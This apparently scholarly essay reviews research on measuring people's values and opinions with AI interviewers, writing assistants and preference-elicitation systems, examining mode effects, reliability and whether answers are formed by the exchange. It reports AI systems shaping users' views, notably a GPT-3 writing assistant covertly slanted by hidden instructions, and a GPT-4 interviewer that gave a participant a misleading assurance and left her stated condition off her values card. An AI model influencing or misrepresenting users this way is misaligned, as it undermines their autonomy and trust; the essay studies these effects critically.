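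To correct for a mode effect, researchers first have to separate the mode's effect on how people answer from its effect on who answers. A web survey may get different results from a telephone survey because it reached different people. In 2011, Statistics Netherlands randomly allocated people in a crime survey to four modes, and *The impact of contact effort and interviewer performance on mode-specific nonresponse* (Schouten, Cobben and colleagues, 2014) used the experiment to study both effects. Another design has the same people answer twice in different modes, while a control group answers twice in the same mode. Suppose the average benevolence score rises by 0.25 among people who switch from assistant A to assistant B, and by 0.05 among people who use A both times. The estimated effect of switching is 0.20, which a researcher can subtract from the average under B.

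The same subtraction can make an individual's profile less accurate. If B raises the benevolence score by 0.5 for half its users and lowers it by 0.1 for the other half, the average effect is still 0.20. Subtracting 0.20 from every score corrects the average, but it leaves the first group's scores 0.3 too high and the second group's 0.3 too low, when the second group's were only 0.1 too low before.

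### Reworded depression questions

The closest test of what happens when a language model rewords a questionnaire took place in April and May 2023. It measured depression and used GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT, both now outdated. Yun and colleagues (a different team from the one that wrote *AI and My Values*) had the models rewrite eight questions, such as how often the person had felt worthless in the past week. The models produced 178 versions, which a psychologist ranked and filtered, leaving 67. An animated agent called Marie then questioned 105 people, with daily sessions planned for two weeks. One group of 35 always heard the standard questions, another heard a randomly chosen rewording of each, and the last heard rewordings along with jokes, anecdotes and sympathetic replies.

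In all three groups, the depression scores correlated at 0.80 or higher with a second, established questionnaire that participants completed at the end. The team also used the alignment method and reported figures of 98% for the intercepts and 99% for the loadings. It would be easy to take these as the share of questions that worked the same way in every group, but they measure something else. A more depressed group gives higher answers to every question, so some differences between the groups' intercepts simply reflect how depressed the groups are. The 98% is the share of the intercept differences that the groups' overall levels explain:

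share explained = 1 − (variation left after allowing for the groups' levels ÷ total variation between groups)

The figure therefore depends on how far apart the groups are. Suppose two groups differ by 0.5 points on the average question, and the gap on a single question typically departs from that average by 0.07. The share explained is 1 − 0.07² ÷ (0.5² + 0.07²), or 98%. If the groups differ by only 0.1 and the 0.07 stays the same, the share falls to 67%, even though the rewording has distorted no question more than before.

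The calculation also treats any overall shift in scores as a difference in depression, whatever its cause. If the rewordings made all eight symptoms sound milder, and people reported each one more often by about the same amount, the figure could still be 98%. Comparing the averages of the randomly assigned groups might reveal such a shift, but with 35 people per group, a difference of almost half a standard deviation could easily arise by chance. The result is good evidence that no question shifted much relative to the others, but weak evidence that the overall level of the scores stayed the same.

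Reliability fell from 0.76 for the standard questions to 0.65 for the rewordings, as measured by Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely the answers to different questions agree. At face value, random error grew from 24% of the variation in scores to 35%. Some rewordings that passed the psychologist's filter help explain the drop. One replaced feeling depressed with changes in sleep patterns, and another replaced feeling like a failure with not contributing enough to society.

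Such changes do limited harm on a depression scale, because a question that moves from one symptom to another still measures depression. They do more harm when measuring Schwartz's values. If a rewording turns a portrait of a dependable friend into a portrait of a caring one, the item now measures a neighboring value, which has its own score.

### Scores from a conversation

*ConvScale* (Qin, Meng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed questions with an interview. The system works through the ten items of the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which measures people's confidence that they can handle difficulties. For each item, one AI component decides whether to ask a follow-up question or move on, and another writes what the interviewer says. A scoring model then extracts the relevant statements and gives a rating with a short explanation. If it finds too little evidence, it searches the rest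 of the transcript. Eighteen people took both the interview and the ordinary questionnaire, half of them starting with the interview.

The two sets of scores did not differ significantly on any item or overall. With only 18 people, this is weak evidence that the scores match. By a rough calculation, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference only if the difference is about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. On the first item, everyone whose two scores differed had moved in the same direction, and the difference was still not significant. The overall scores correlated at 0.58, but the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.82.

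Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 for the questionnaire and 0.60 for the interview scores, so noise could explain most of the disagreement between them. Correcting the correlation for both reliabilities raises it to about 0.81, so the two methods may largely measure the same thing, with the interview less precise. The factor analysis makes this doubtful, because the correction assumes that the items in each set measure one underlying trait. Nine of the ten questionnaire items loaded on a common factor, but only four of the interview items did. Factor analysis with 18 people is unstable, so the loss of structure also needs to be tested in a larger study.

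Participants also saw their two scores side by side and chose between them where they differed. They preferred the interview score in 38 of 72 decisions and their own rating in 31. Some thought the interview score captured abilities they had played down, and others objected that it was generalised from a single example. These choices can't show which score was more accurate, because the screen displayed the system's explanation and supporting quotations next to its rating, which may have swayed participants.

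### Agreement and dropout in larger AI interviews

A much larger experiment shows how readily people go along with an AI's reading of their answers. In July 2024, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues randomly assigned 1,800 people to an ordinary survey or to one of two versions with a chatbot built on GPT-3 (*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, 2026). The questions covered the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and occupations, so the study measured opinions and facts. In one version, the chatbot assigned each written answer to a category and asked the respondent whether the category was right, and in the other it asked for more detail.

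Depending on the question, respondents confirmed 92% to 96% of the categories the chatbot proposed. Human coders who read samples of the answers agreed with only 61% to 91%. Coders have to guess what respondents meant, so their mistakes may explain some of this gap. But Barari and colleagues found another sign of acquiescence in how rarely respondents chose "none of the above". They chose it less than 5% of the time, while coders thought it was the right category for 10% to 40% of the answers.

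This kind of acquiescence is harder to correct than acquiescence in questionnaires. A respondent who agrees with every portrait raises all the scores together, which centring corrects, but agreeing with an assistant's summary moves the respondent towards whatever the assistant proposed. If assistant A suggests to Mara that she cares most about her family and assistant B suggests that she cares most about her career, she may say yes to both, and the same habit of agreeing would then raise different values in the two interviews.

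Supporters of the mode view can fairly reply that survey organisations already forbid interviewers to suggest answers and could hold assistants to the same rule. Barari and colleagues suggest a milder remedy, in which the chatbot marks its guess within a full list of categories instead of asking a yes-or-no question. They also found that category frequencies correlated at 0.75 to 0.88 between the conditions, so the chatbot didn't grossly distort the overall results. Many individuals could still have been misclassified, however.

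Asking for more detail made answers to the two opinion questions more specific and better explained, but the extra words rarely added anything new to the sample as a whole. It also doubled the average interview length to six minutes and increased dropout at the first question by two to three percentage points.

Dropout was a more serious problem in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration policy with an AI interviewer by voice, by text or by whichever they preferred. Only 571 remained in the analysis. The team couldn't match the interview and survey records of about a quarter of the respondents, who had to type in an identification number themselves. Others did not finish, mostly people assigned to voice. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but if people who dislike speaking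 to a machine leave the voice group and stay in the text group, the remaining groups may already have different attitudes when they are measured.

Respondents who finished rated the interviewer as polite, clear and impartial. These ratings don't rule out a shared influence on the answers, because a respondent who sees one interview can't tell whether the same assistant leans the same way with everyone. Wuttke and colleagues leave interviewer effects and model biases as open questions. The voice and text interviews used different OpenAI models, and the spoken interviews produced about twice as many words, an average of 609 compared with 300. The text interviewer ran at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that adds randomness to a model's replies, so it could respond differently to two people who had written the same thing.

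An AI telephone interviewer can follow a script closely. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that read questions in their exact wording and randomised their order when the survey required it. VKL Research, which built the system, ran two pilots with the survey firm SSRS. In the second, the system called 104 members of a representative US panel. Seventy answered the phone, 29 hung up during the introduction, and 30 completed the survey. Among people who answered at least one question, 73% finished, up from 32% in the first pilot six weeks earlier. These rates are not directly comparable, because the pilots used different questions and took place on different days of the week, and some people in the second pilot had a shorter questionnaire. Among those given the long version in the second pilot, 57% finished.

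One fix made between the pilots affected which answers the system recorded. In the first pilot, when a respondent said "liberal" and the options were "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", the system sometimes recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking. In the second, it asked which one the person meant. Four of the six answers in the PVQ-RR are on the "like me" side, so an assistant that hears "yes, that's like me" over the phone must also either guess or ask. Two assistants that read every portrait word for word could still produce different scores if they handled such replies differently. The pilots were too small to estimate how survey mode affects answers, and Leybzon and colleagues leave that to larger studies.

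### The comparison that is missing

These projects show that AI interviews are feasible and that many people accept them, but not that the resulting scores are equivalent to those from a questionnaire or another AI interviewer. No published study appears to have given the same value questionnaire through two assistants and tested whether the scores were equivalent. Survey researchers do test other new modes for equivalence. *Measurement Invariance of Survey Data* (Zavala-Rojas et al.) compares in-person interviews with video interviews and treats equivalence as a condition for analysing the two sets of answers together.

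A pre-test by Wuttke and colleagues suggests that changing the model can change how an AI interviewer behaves. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before they planned to begin fieldwork, and they tried it with the instructions they had developed for GPT-4o. The new model asked too many follow-up questions, strayed from the topic and made the interviews far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. The pre-test didn't measure whether people expressed different attitudes as a result, but an interviewer that probes more and wanders off topic gives them more chances to do so.

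A telephone survey can use the same mode for decades, and a correction that researchers estimate once may remain useful for years. With AI, each combination of model, instructions and interface might need its own correction. Because AI interviews are cheap, a survey organisation could estimate a new correction when a provider releases a new model. If the old version is still available, the organisation could randomly assign some respondents to each version, or have the same people answer through both, which takes fewer respondents. Large interview programmes have enough respondents for this. Anthropic Interviewer, which Wuttke and colleagues cite as an example of AI-led interviewing, had collected the views of 1,250 professionals by December 2025.

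Even a well-designed correction assumes that the interview doesn't change the values it measures. In Wuttke and colleagues' study, everyone completed the standard survey after the AI interview, and the team acknowledges that the conversation may have primed the survey answers. If it did, the survey scores already included some of the interviewer's influence, and subtracting one set of scores from the other would underestimate that influence.

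## The case that the exchange helps form the answer

Subtracting an assistant's influence from Mara's scores makes sense only if she had a value profile before the interview. On a rival view, people often have no ready answer to a question about their priorities and build one when asked, from whatever the question and the conversation bring to mind. An assistant that chooses which considerations come up would then help form the answer, and there may be no earlier answer to recover.

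Psychologists call a preference constructed when the method of asking helps to create it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two gambles and also to put a price on each. Many chose a gamble with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, then set a higher price on the one they had turned down. No single ranking of the two gambles fits both answers. Slovic's explanation was that people setting a price start from the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money, while people choosing pay more attention to the odds. Psychologists don't claim that people construct every answer, since someone who has drunk coffee every morning for ten years, for example, already knows whether she prefers it to tea.

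### How an assistant could change an answer without arguing

In the most widely accepted account of how people answer survey questions, respondents work out what the question means (comprehension), recall relevant information (retrieval), weigh it up (judgment) and pick one of the options (response). *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) takes this four-stage account from the psychologist Roger Tourangeau and his co-authors.

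An assistant can affect every stage. It interferes with comprehension if it explains a portrait misleadingly, and with response if it records a vague "yes, that's like me" as the wrong number. The mode view handles these cases well, because Mara's own priorities are intact and the assistant has only distorted them. On the rival view, she does not yet have a finished answer for the assistant to distort during retrieval and judgment.

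The political scientist John Zaller described this part of the process in 1992 as a kind of sampling. People answer from the considerations that are most recent and accessible in their memory. Suppose Mara could think of ten considerations that bear on whether family or career matters more to her, six for family and four for career. If three come to mind at random and she goes with the majority, she puts family first 67% of the time. If an assistant's friendly question about her job brings one career consideration to mind and leaves the other two to chance, that falls to 42%, although she has learned nothing new and nobody has argued with her.

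In this example, if Mara filled in the same paper form twice without an assistant, her two answers would agree only 56% of the time. An assistant that always raised the same two career considerations would make her put career first every time. Her answers would look perfectly reliable until the provider changed the model. If this is how people answer, high reliability under one assistant is weak evidence that the profile would stay the same under another.

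### Interviews before and after the question

Austin and colleagues tested whether an AI interview changes political attitudes. In December 2024 they randomly assigned 2,243 people in the United States to five groups and asked them whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the country. The first group only chose answers on seven-point scales. The second chose an answer and then replied to a fixed question asking why they held that position. The third chose an answer and then talked to an AI interviewer, the fourth talked to the interviewer before choosing, and the fifth only talked to the interviewer. The researchers instructed the interviewer to probe for reasons and feelings, ask whether counter-arguments might change the person's mind, avoid leading questions and stop after three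 follow-up questions.

People who talked to the AI before choosing an answer were more favourable to legal status for immigrants by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57), or about 0.18 standard deviations. Austin and colleagues found no such shift on tariffs. The comparison is fair because people were randomly assigned to groups and the other three groups chose their answers before any follow-up. However, the conversation wasn't the only difference, because the AI-first group also read a sentence saying that they had now thought the issue through and asking them to summarise their thoughts. No group answered a fixed "why?" before choosing, so a few minutes of writing without any AI might have shifted the answers as much.

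A supporter of the mode view could call the 0.35 a mode effect and subtract it. The results for the groups that chose first are harder to explain that way. Near the end of the survey, after questions about politics and personality, everyone answered the same two policy questions again. The wording and options hadn't changed, so a conversation in between could affect the second answer only by affecting the respondent. The table gives the differences from the group that had no follow-up.

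| Follow-up after the first answer | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Share who later changed their answer, fixed "why?" | +6 points | +3 points |
| Share who later changed their answer, AI interview | +13 points | +8 points |
| Average move towards the extremes, fixed "why?" | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| Average move towards the extremes, AI interview | 0.064 | 0.045 |

The last two rows measure polarisation in scale points. A move of 0.064 is tiny, equivalent to 64 people in every 1,000 moving one point away from the middle and nobody else moving. IDEA at The Ohio State University's press summary of the study, *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), links the polarisation to the conversation with the AI but doesn't mention that the estimates for the fixed question were similar. On immigration, the two estimates are almost the same. The intervals for the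 fixed question just include zero and those for the AI interview don't, but this is not evidence that the effects differ. Most of the polarisation may come from being asked for reasons, whether or not an AI does the asking.

It doesn't explain all of the changed answers. The AI interview led about seven more people in every hundred to change their answer on immigration than the fixed question did, and about five more on tariffs. A rough calculation suggests that neither gap is likely to be due to chance. On immigration, the fixed question added about 60 changes per 1,000 respondents, and the AI interview added about 70 more. If every extra change was a single step, the figures suggest that nearly all of the first 60 were outward, while the other 70 were split between about 38 outward and 32 inward. These numbers are very uncertain, and the split on tariffs was less even. But if the pattern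 is real, the AI's tailored questions mostly unsettled people's answers without pushing them in a common direction. Such changes largely cancel out in an average across many people, but they remain in one person's profile.

The interviews also affected which reasons people gave. The AI drew out 0.75 more reasons per person on immigration than the fixed question did, and 0.63 more on tariffs. The reasons also varied with whether people chose an answer before or after the interview. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they had chosen an answer first, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. About nine of the 41 reasons differed clearly in frequency between the two orders, whereas chance alone would produce about two. A language model labelled the reasons, and only four of the 300 labels the team checked were clearly wrong.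 The effect of order is the study's most direct support for Zaller's account, because the same interviewer with the same instructions brought different considerations to mind depending on when it spoke to people.

The AI seems to have helped form respondents' answers without arguing with them. It broke some instruction in about half the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. It corrected respondents in about 6% of interviews and pushed back against their opinions in about 5%, and Austin and colleagues think even these figures are too high. But it broadened the discussion in about 70% of interviews, and an interviewer can decide what people think about next while still following a rule against leading questions.

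Two results fit poorly with the constructed-answer view. If people build answers because they lack ready ones, the interviews should have had the largest effects on topics where the fewest people had made up their minds. Among those who gave both a scale answer and written reasons, 161 were neutral on tariffs and only 66 on immigration, yet the effects were larger on immigration. The effects should also have been larger among people who know little about politics. Austin and colleagues made 588 comparisons by political knowledge, personality, party and other characteristics, and found clear differences in 3.7% of them, fewer than expected by chance. Neither result is decisive, because a neutral answer can be a considered one and comparing subgroups requires much larger samples than comparing whole groups. Still, the study gives stronger evidence that interviews change answers than that they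 do so because people had no answer before.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant is a stronger test than an interviewer of whether taking part in an exchange changes what people think, because it proposes words instead of leaving people to find their own. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant based on GPT-3. Following hidden instructions, the assistant argued in one group that social media is good for society and in the other that it is bad. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word or ignore.

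The participants then answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Jakesch and colleagues had deliberately made the slant strong to find out how much influence was possible. Yet the interviewer in Austin and colleagues' experiment, which was told not to lead anyone, still shifted answers on immigration by 0.18. The comparison is loose because the topics and scales differ, but telling an assistant to be neutral doesn't guarantee a small effect.

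Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its slanted suggestions were unbalanced. At the end, participants reported what they had believed before they started writing. These recollections leaned towards the assistant's side by 14% of a standard deviation, although random assignment meant that the groups' earlier opinions differed only by chance. If Mara's assistant had changed her views, she would probably understate the change when asked about it.

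Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the assistant's arguments gradually won people over, because the posts differed from the first sentence. They suggest that people may partly infer what they think from what they have just written. A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tried to separate the effect of writing with an assistant from the effect of the information it provides. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in the first of the follow-up's two experiments. Some wrote alone, some saw suggestions favouring testing as they typed, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before they started. The live suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone,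 and had a stronger effect than the list.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. Comparing them with the whole control group is less reliable than comparing the randomised groups, because people who rejected every suggestion may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, the result suggests that an assistant's words can affect people who don't adopt them. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. One possibility she raised is that the suggestions made one side's arguments more accessible in people's working memory. This is close to Zaller's account and would also apply to people who accepted no suggestions.

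The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its side, while the control group didn't move. The team warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others straight after they finished writing, but neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. These measures may have failed partly because people didn't see the bias. Roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A disclaimer at the start of a value interview would probably do little to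 keep the assistant's leanings out of the answers.

Text can influence people without an exchange, though conversation seems to strengthen the effect. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Spiro, 2025) describes an experiment that placed AI summaries of four debated topics among search results. People who saw a summary reported attitudes closer to its stance than people who saw none, and a summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle. So an assistant that never converses with Mara, but shows a short explanation beside each portrait, may still influence what she weighs.

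All the writing studies measured opinions soon after exposure. They can't show whether the shifts lasted, or whether repeated use makes them larger.

### Preferences collected to train AI

Developers who train AI systems also ask people for their preferences, and must choose what to ask and how to present it on screen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of an AI system's outputs, developers use the choices to estimate what people want, and the system learns to produce outputs that score well by that estimate. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) deliberately changed how people made these comparisons. They used a delivery game and taught all participants its scoring rules, so the researchers knew what the participants were aiming for.

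Even when people have the same known aim, they can disagree about which of two routes is better, because they may compare the points scored so far or the best total each route can still lead to. Suppose, as in one of the paper's illustrations, that each move loses one point, a coin earns one point, and reaching the goal earns 50. A vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. On route A it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. On route B it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. Route A is one point ahead so far, but it leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the goal instead of seven, so with the best possible play from there it ends up five points behind.

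An RLHF algorithm has to assume which comparison people make. It commonly uses a formula of this form:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The formula gives a 73% chance that someone prefers A if the scores are the points so far, but a chance below 1% if they measure how far each route falls short of the best possible play, which the paper calls regret. An algorithm built on the wrong comparison will infer people's preferences incorrectly.

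In the first experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, some participants saw the points each route had collected, others saw how far each route fell short of the best play, and others saw no number. The researchers asked everyone which route showed better behaviour and didn't tell anyone to use the numbers. With 39 to 43 people in each group, those who saw either number made choices that fitted it better than the choices of people who saw none. Training people to compare routes in one of the two ways also shifted their choices toward that measure, with ten people per group. When the trained participants moved on to a new game with different scoring, only the habit of counting points so far carried over. The researchers suspect that the other group was tired from learning the harder calculation and then a new game.

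Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Each group of nine people answered one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The question about immediate outcomes significantly moved choices towards the path with more points so far. The question about decision-making had no significant effect on how well choices fitted the best-play comparison. In a version of the game with random tunnels, neither of two reworded questions had a significant effect of the kind intended. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved choices towards a comparison that it wasn't meant to encourage. The tests compared individual choices even though each person made dozens of them, so they probably overstate the evidence from nine or ten people.

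The wording experiment is weak evidence for constructed preferences, because asking about immediate outcomes is asking a different question, which should be expected to get a different answer. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with numbers on the screen, where the question stayed the same. There, the display changed how people turned a fixed aim into a choice, which in Tourangeau's terms is an effect on judgment.

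This influence can be useful to developers. In most of the experiments, the algorithm learned the scoring rules more accurately from the influenced groups' choices. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could tell that the choices had improved only because they had written the rules themselves. Nobody has a list of rules for Mara's values to check two assistants against. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their judgments when they believed their answers would train an AI system. If Mara knows that an assistant will learn from her profile, she may describe the priorities she wants the assistant to have, which could differ from her own.

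### The objection that values are more stable

These experiments all measured opinions about policies and social media, or choices between routes in a newly learned game, rather than values. Someone who has cared for her family for thirty years has had far more chances to work out how much her family matters to her than to decide what she thinks about tariffs. If people construct answers mainly when they don't already have a settled one, they may rarely do so when asked about their values. The 57 portraits of the PVQ-RR also cover many situations, so a single consideration raised by an assistant would affect only a few of the answers.

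The objection is stronger for how important each value is to a person on its own than for the order of the values, which Mara may never have had to decide. If two values, such as family and independence, matter almost equally to her, she may have to work out their order on the spot, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants had to work out their answers about the gambles.

Small effects would matter here. Schwartz and Cieciuch's median scores for the first and fifth values are only 0.29 points apart. If an interview moved a value score by 0.18 standard deviations, as it did for immigration attitudes, and the standard deviation was about one point, the shift would cover more than half of that distance. Values may not move this much, but the brief shift in reported priorities that Rahman and colleagues found suggests that they can move. The argument for constructed answers doesn't apply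 equally to the whole profile, though. An assistant is unlikely to talk Mara into putting power over people first if she has always put it last. It could much more easily affect which of her top five values ranks first, and an AI system built around her priorities may use that part of the profile most.

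## The case that answers given after reflection with an AI are better

An assistant that helps form Mara's answer may also improve it. She rates 57 portraits one after another, and a rating she gives in five seconds may come from a slogan, a bad day at work or a misreading. If she then talks it over with the assistant and changes her mind, her second answer could be closer to what she values. On this view, how each change came about matters more than whether two assistants produce the same scores. A change is an improvement if Mara would endorse it knowing how it happened, and harmful if the assistant flattered, pressured or misled her into it.

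In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) distinguish people who change their values after reconsidering what is important, and would endorse the change on further thought, from people whose values drift because of manipulation or outside pressure. A higher achievement score looks the same in both cases. Edelman and colleagues make the same complaint about inferring values from behaviour, since someone who puts career before relationships may be acting on ambition or giving in to social pressure. Anyone who accepts this would judge an assistant mainly by its conversations and worry little if its scores differed from another assistant's.

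### Learning one person's definition of respect

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that uses a dialogue to find out what a person means by a value. It then turns the dialogue into a reward model, a program that scores an AI agent's behaviour so the agent can learn from the scores. In their first study, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for a figure that picks apples on a grid of four orchards, each with a different owner.

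The system sorts recordings of the figure's behaviour into groups and shows a typical example from each. The participant says whether the figure is being respectful and why. A language model (GPT-3.5, now outdated) guesses which features the participant is using, such as whether the figure stays in its own orchard, and suggests others to consider. The participant responds to the guesses and suggestions, and anyone whose definition has changed goes through the examples again. The system then looks for the example it is least sure about, using this measure:

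uncertainty = 1 − |probability of "respectful" − probability of "disrespectful"|

An example that the model rates 55% to 45% has an uncertainty of 0.9, and one rated 95% to 5% has an uncertainty of 0.1. Once the participant has explained the uncertain example too, the conversation serves as the reward model. The language model rereads it each time it judges whether a new behaviour is respectful.

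In a second study, nine people used the system to say what a driverless car should do when every option harms someone. After the dialogue, participants in both studies labelled 50 new cases, and Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to compare several ways of predicting the labels. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Respect (21 people) | Driverless cars (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
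| Same examples without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue needed only four examples from each person in the first study and six in the second. It did best on respect, where people disagreed more and a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. On driverless cars, people agreed more, and a simple network with 30 labels per person beat the dialogue by 14 points.

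Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection helps. The table shows that a record of the reflection helps predict people's later labels, but not that those labels are better than the ones people would have given before. Everyone labelled the cases after the dialogue, so if the system had talked a participant into a new definition of respect, she would have labelled the cases by that definition, and the transcript in which she adopted it would have predicted her labels well. Interviews suggest this sometimes happened. Several participants reconsidered or revised their definitions after the system suggested alternatives, although others kept their original view. To tell whether the answers are better or only different, researchers would need a control group that labels the cases without any dialogue, and independent evidence of which labels people stand by.

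### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collected reflective answers from a whole population to guide the training of AI models. Unlike Schwartz, they define a value as a set of things a person attends to when making a choice, where the person considers that attention part of living well. Two people who value honesty may therefore hold different values, if one attends to the strength of the evidence and the other to how listeners could misunderstand. The procedure produces no scores, so it provides evidence about how an assistant draws out values but not about how stable a PVQ-RR profile is.

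Klingefjord and colleagues tried a procedure they call moral graph elicitation with 500 people representative of the United States. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a boy who won't do his homework, and one about which weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. When a participant answered with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. The chatbot then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant could revise. About 97% of participants received a card.

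Before showing a participant the new card, the system checked whether someone else had already expressed the same value. If so, the participant saw the earlier card and said how well it fitted. This left 85 distinct values.

Participants then judged which values were wiser. The paper defines one value as wiser than another in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it with further concerns. Few people could apply this definition unaided, so GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. In one story, someone who has always relied on discipline notices during a chat about astronomy that curiosity is a better route to achievement. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser. If most readers of a story agreed, the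 system drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 100 arrows, and the team ranked its values with PageRank, an algorithm created to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A value therefore gains more when it is judged wiser than a value that was itself judged wiser than others.

About 89% of participants felt well represented by the procedure, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. An appendix reports the same 89% as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, which is a much stronger claim than the question about a fair place can support.

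The published transcript of one interview shows how much the interviewer can affect the value recorded. The participant began by writing that abortion is murder. The chatbot asked about decisions in her own life, and she described a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. It then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted this for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. She repeated her condition, and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. The card shown in the transcript doesn't contain the condition. The assurance doesn't fit the project's purpose, which was to combine everyone's cards into guidance for a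 single model. A different assistant might have recorded a different value by adding the condition to the card or asking her why it mattered. Her agreement is doubtful by the reflective view's own standard, since she might not have agreed if she had known what the card was for.

The stories are another way for the model to influence the result. GPT-4 had instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story may sway readers. One check would be to reverse the stories. For example, someone who keeps switching hobbies could learn that curiosity achieves little without discipline. If readers judged that change a gain in wisdom too, the direction of the arrow would depend on which story the model wrote.

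Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the procedure with a different model. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes what the team planned after the first trial, which was to gather values globally and train a model on them. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a follow-up grant meant to pay for synthetic training data and a fine-tuned model, not for new interviews, and his final report on the grant gives no results. A rerun would be worth doing. GPT-4 conducted the interviews, helped merge the cards and wrote the stories, so researchers could replace it in one role at a time to find out where the choice of model matters.

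### Deliberative polls as a standard

Participants' approval is a weak test of whether an assistant improved their answers, because people may approve of a conversation that misled them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of AI models with that of deliberative polls, which many people consider fair. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this kind of poll in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the survey again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a good way to change one's mind about it.

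Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered voting, taxes, benefits, climate and energy. Each of 4,088 Americans rated proposals on one of 12 topics, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after chatting with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the others discussed travel. The researchers gave the models no instructions except not to reveal their names.

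After conversations that lasted ten minutes on average, people's ratings differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points on the American policy questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. These averages count changes in either direction and include random variation. A person whose opinion hasn't changed, but whose ratings typically vary by 0.8 points each time, would show an average difference of about 0.9. But Hewitt and colleagues found that the shifts were significantly larger than those in the travel group, so the discussions did have an effect.

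Proposals that had gained support in a deliberative poll also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. This held for both sets of questions, and the travel group showed no clear sign of it. This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary conversation with an AI can change opinions in roughly the way that careful discussion among people does. But it concerns average attitudes to policies, not anyone's values, and a correlation can't show whether a model raised support for every proposal equally.

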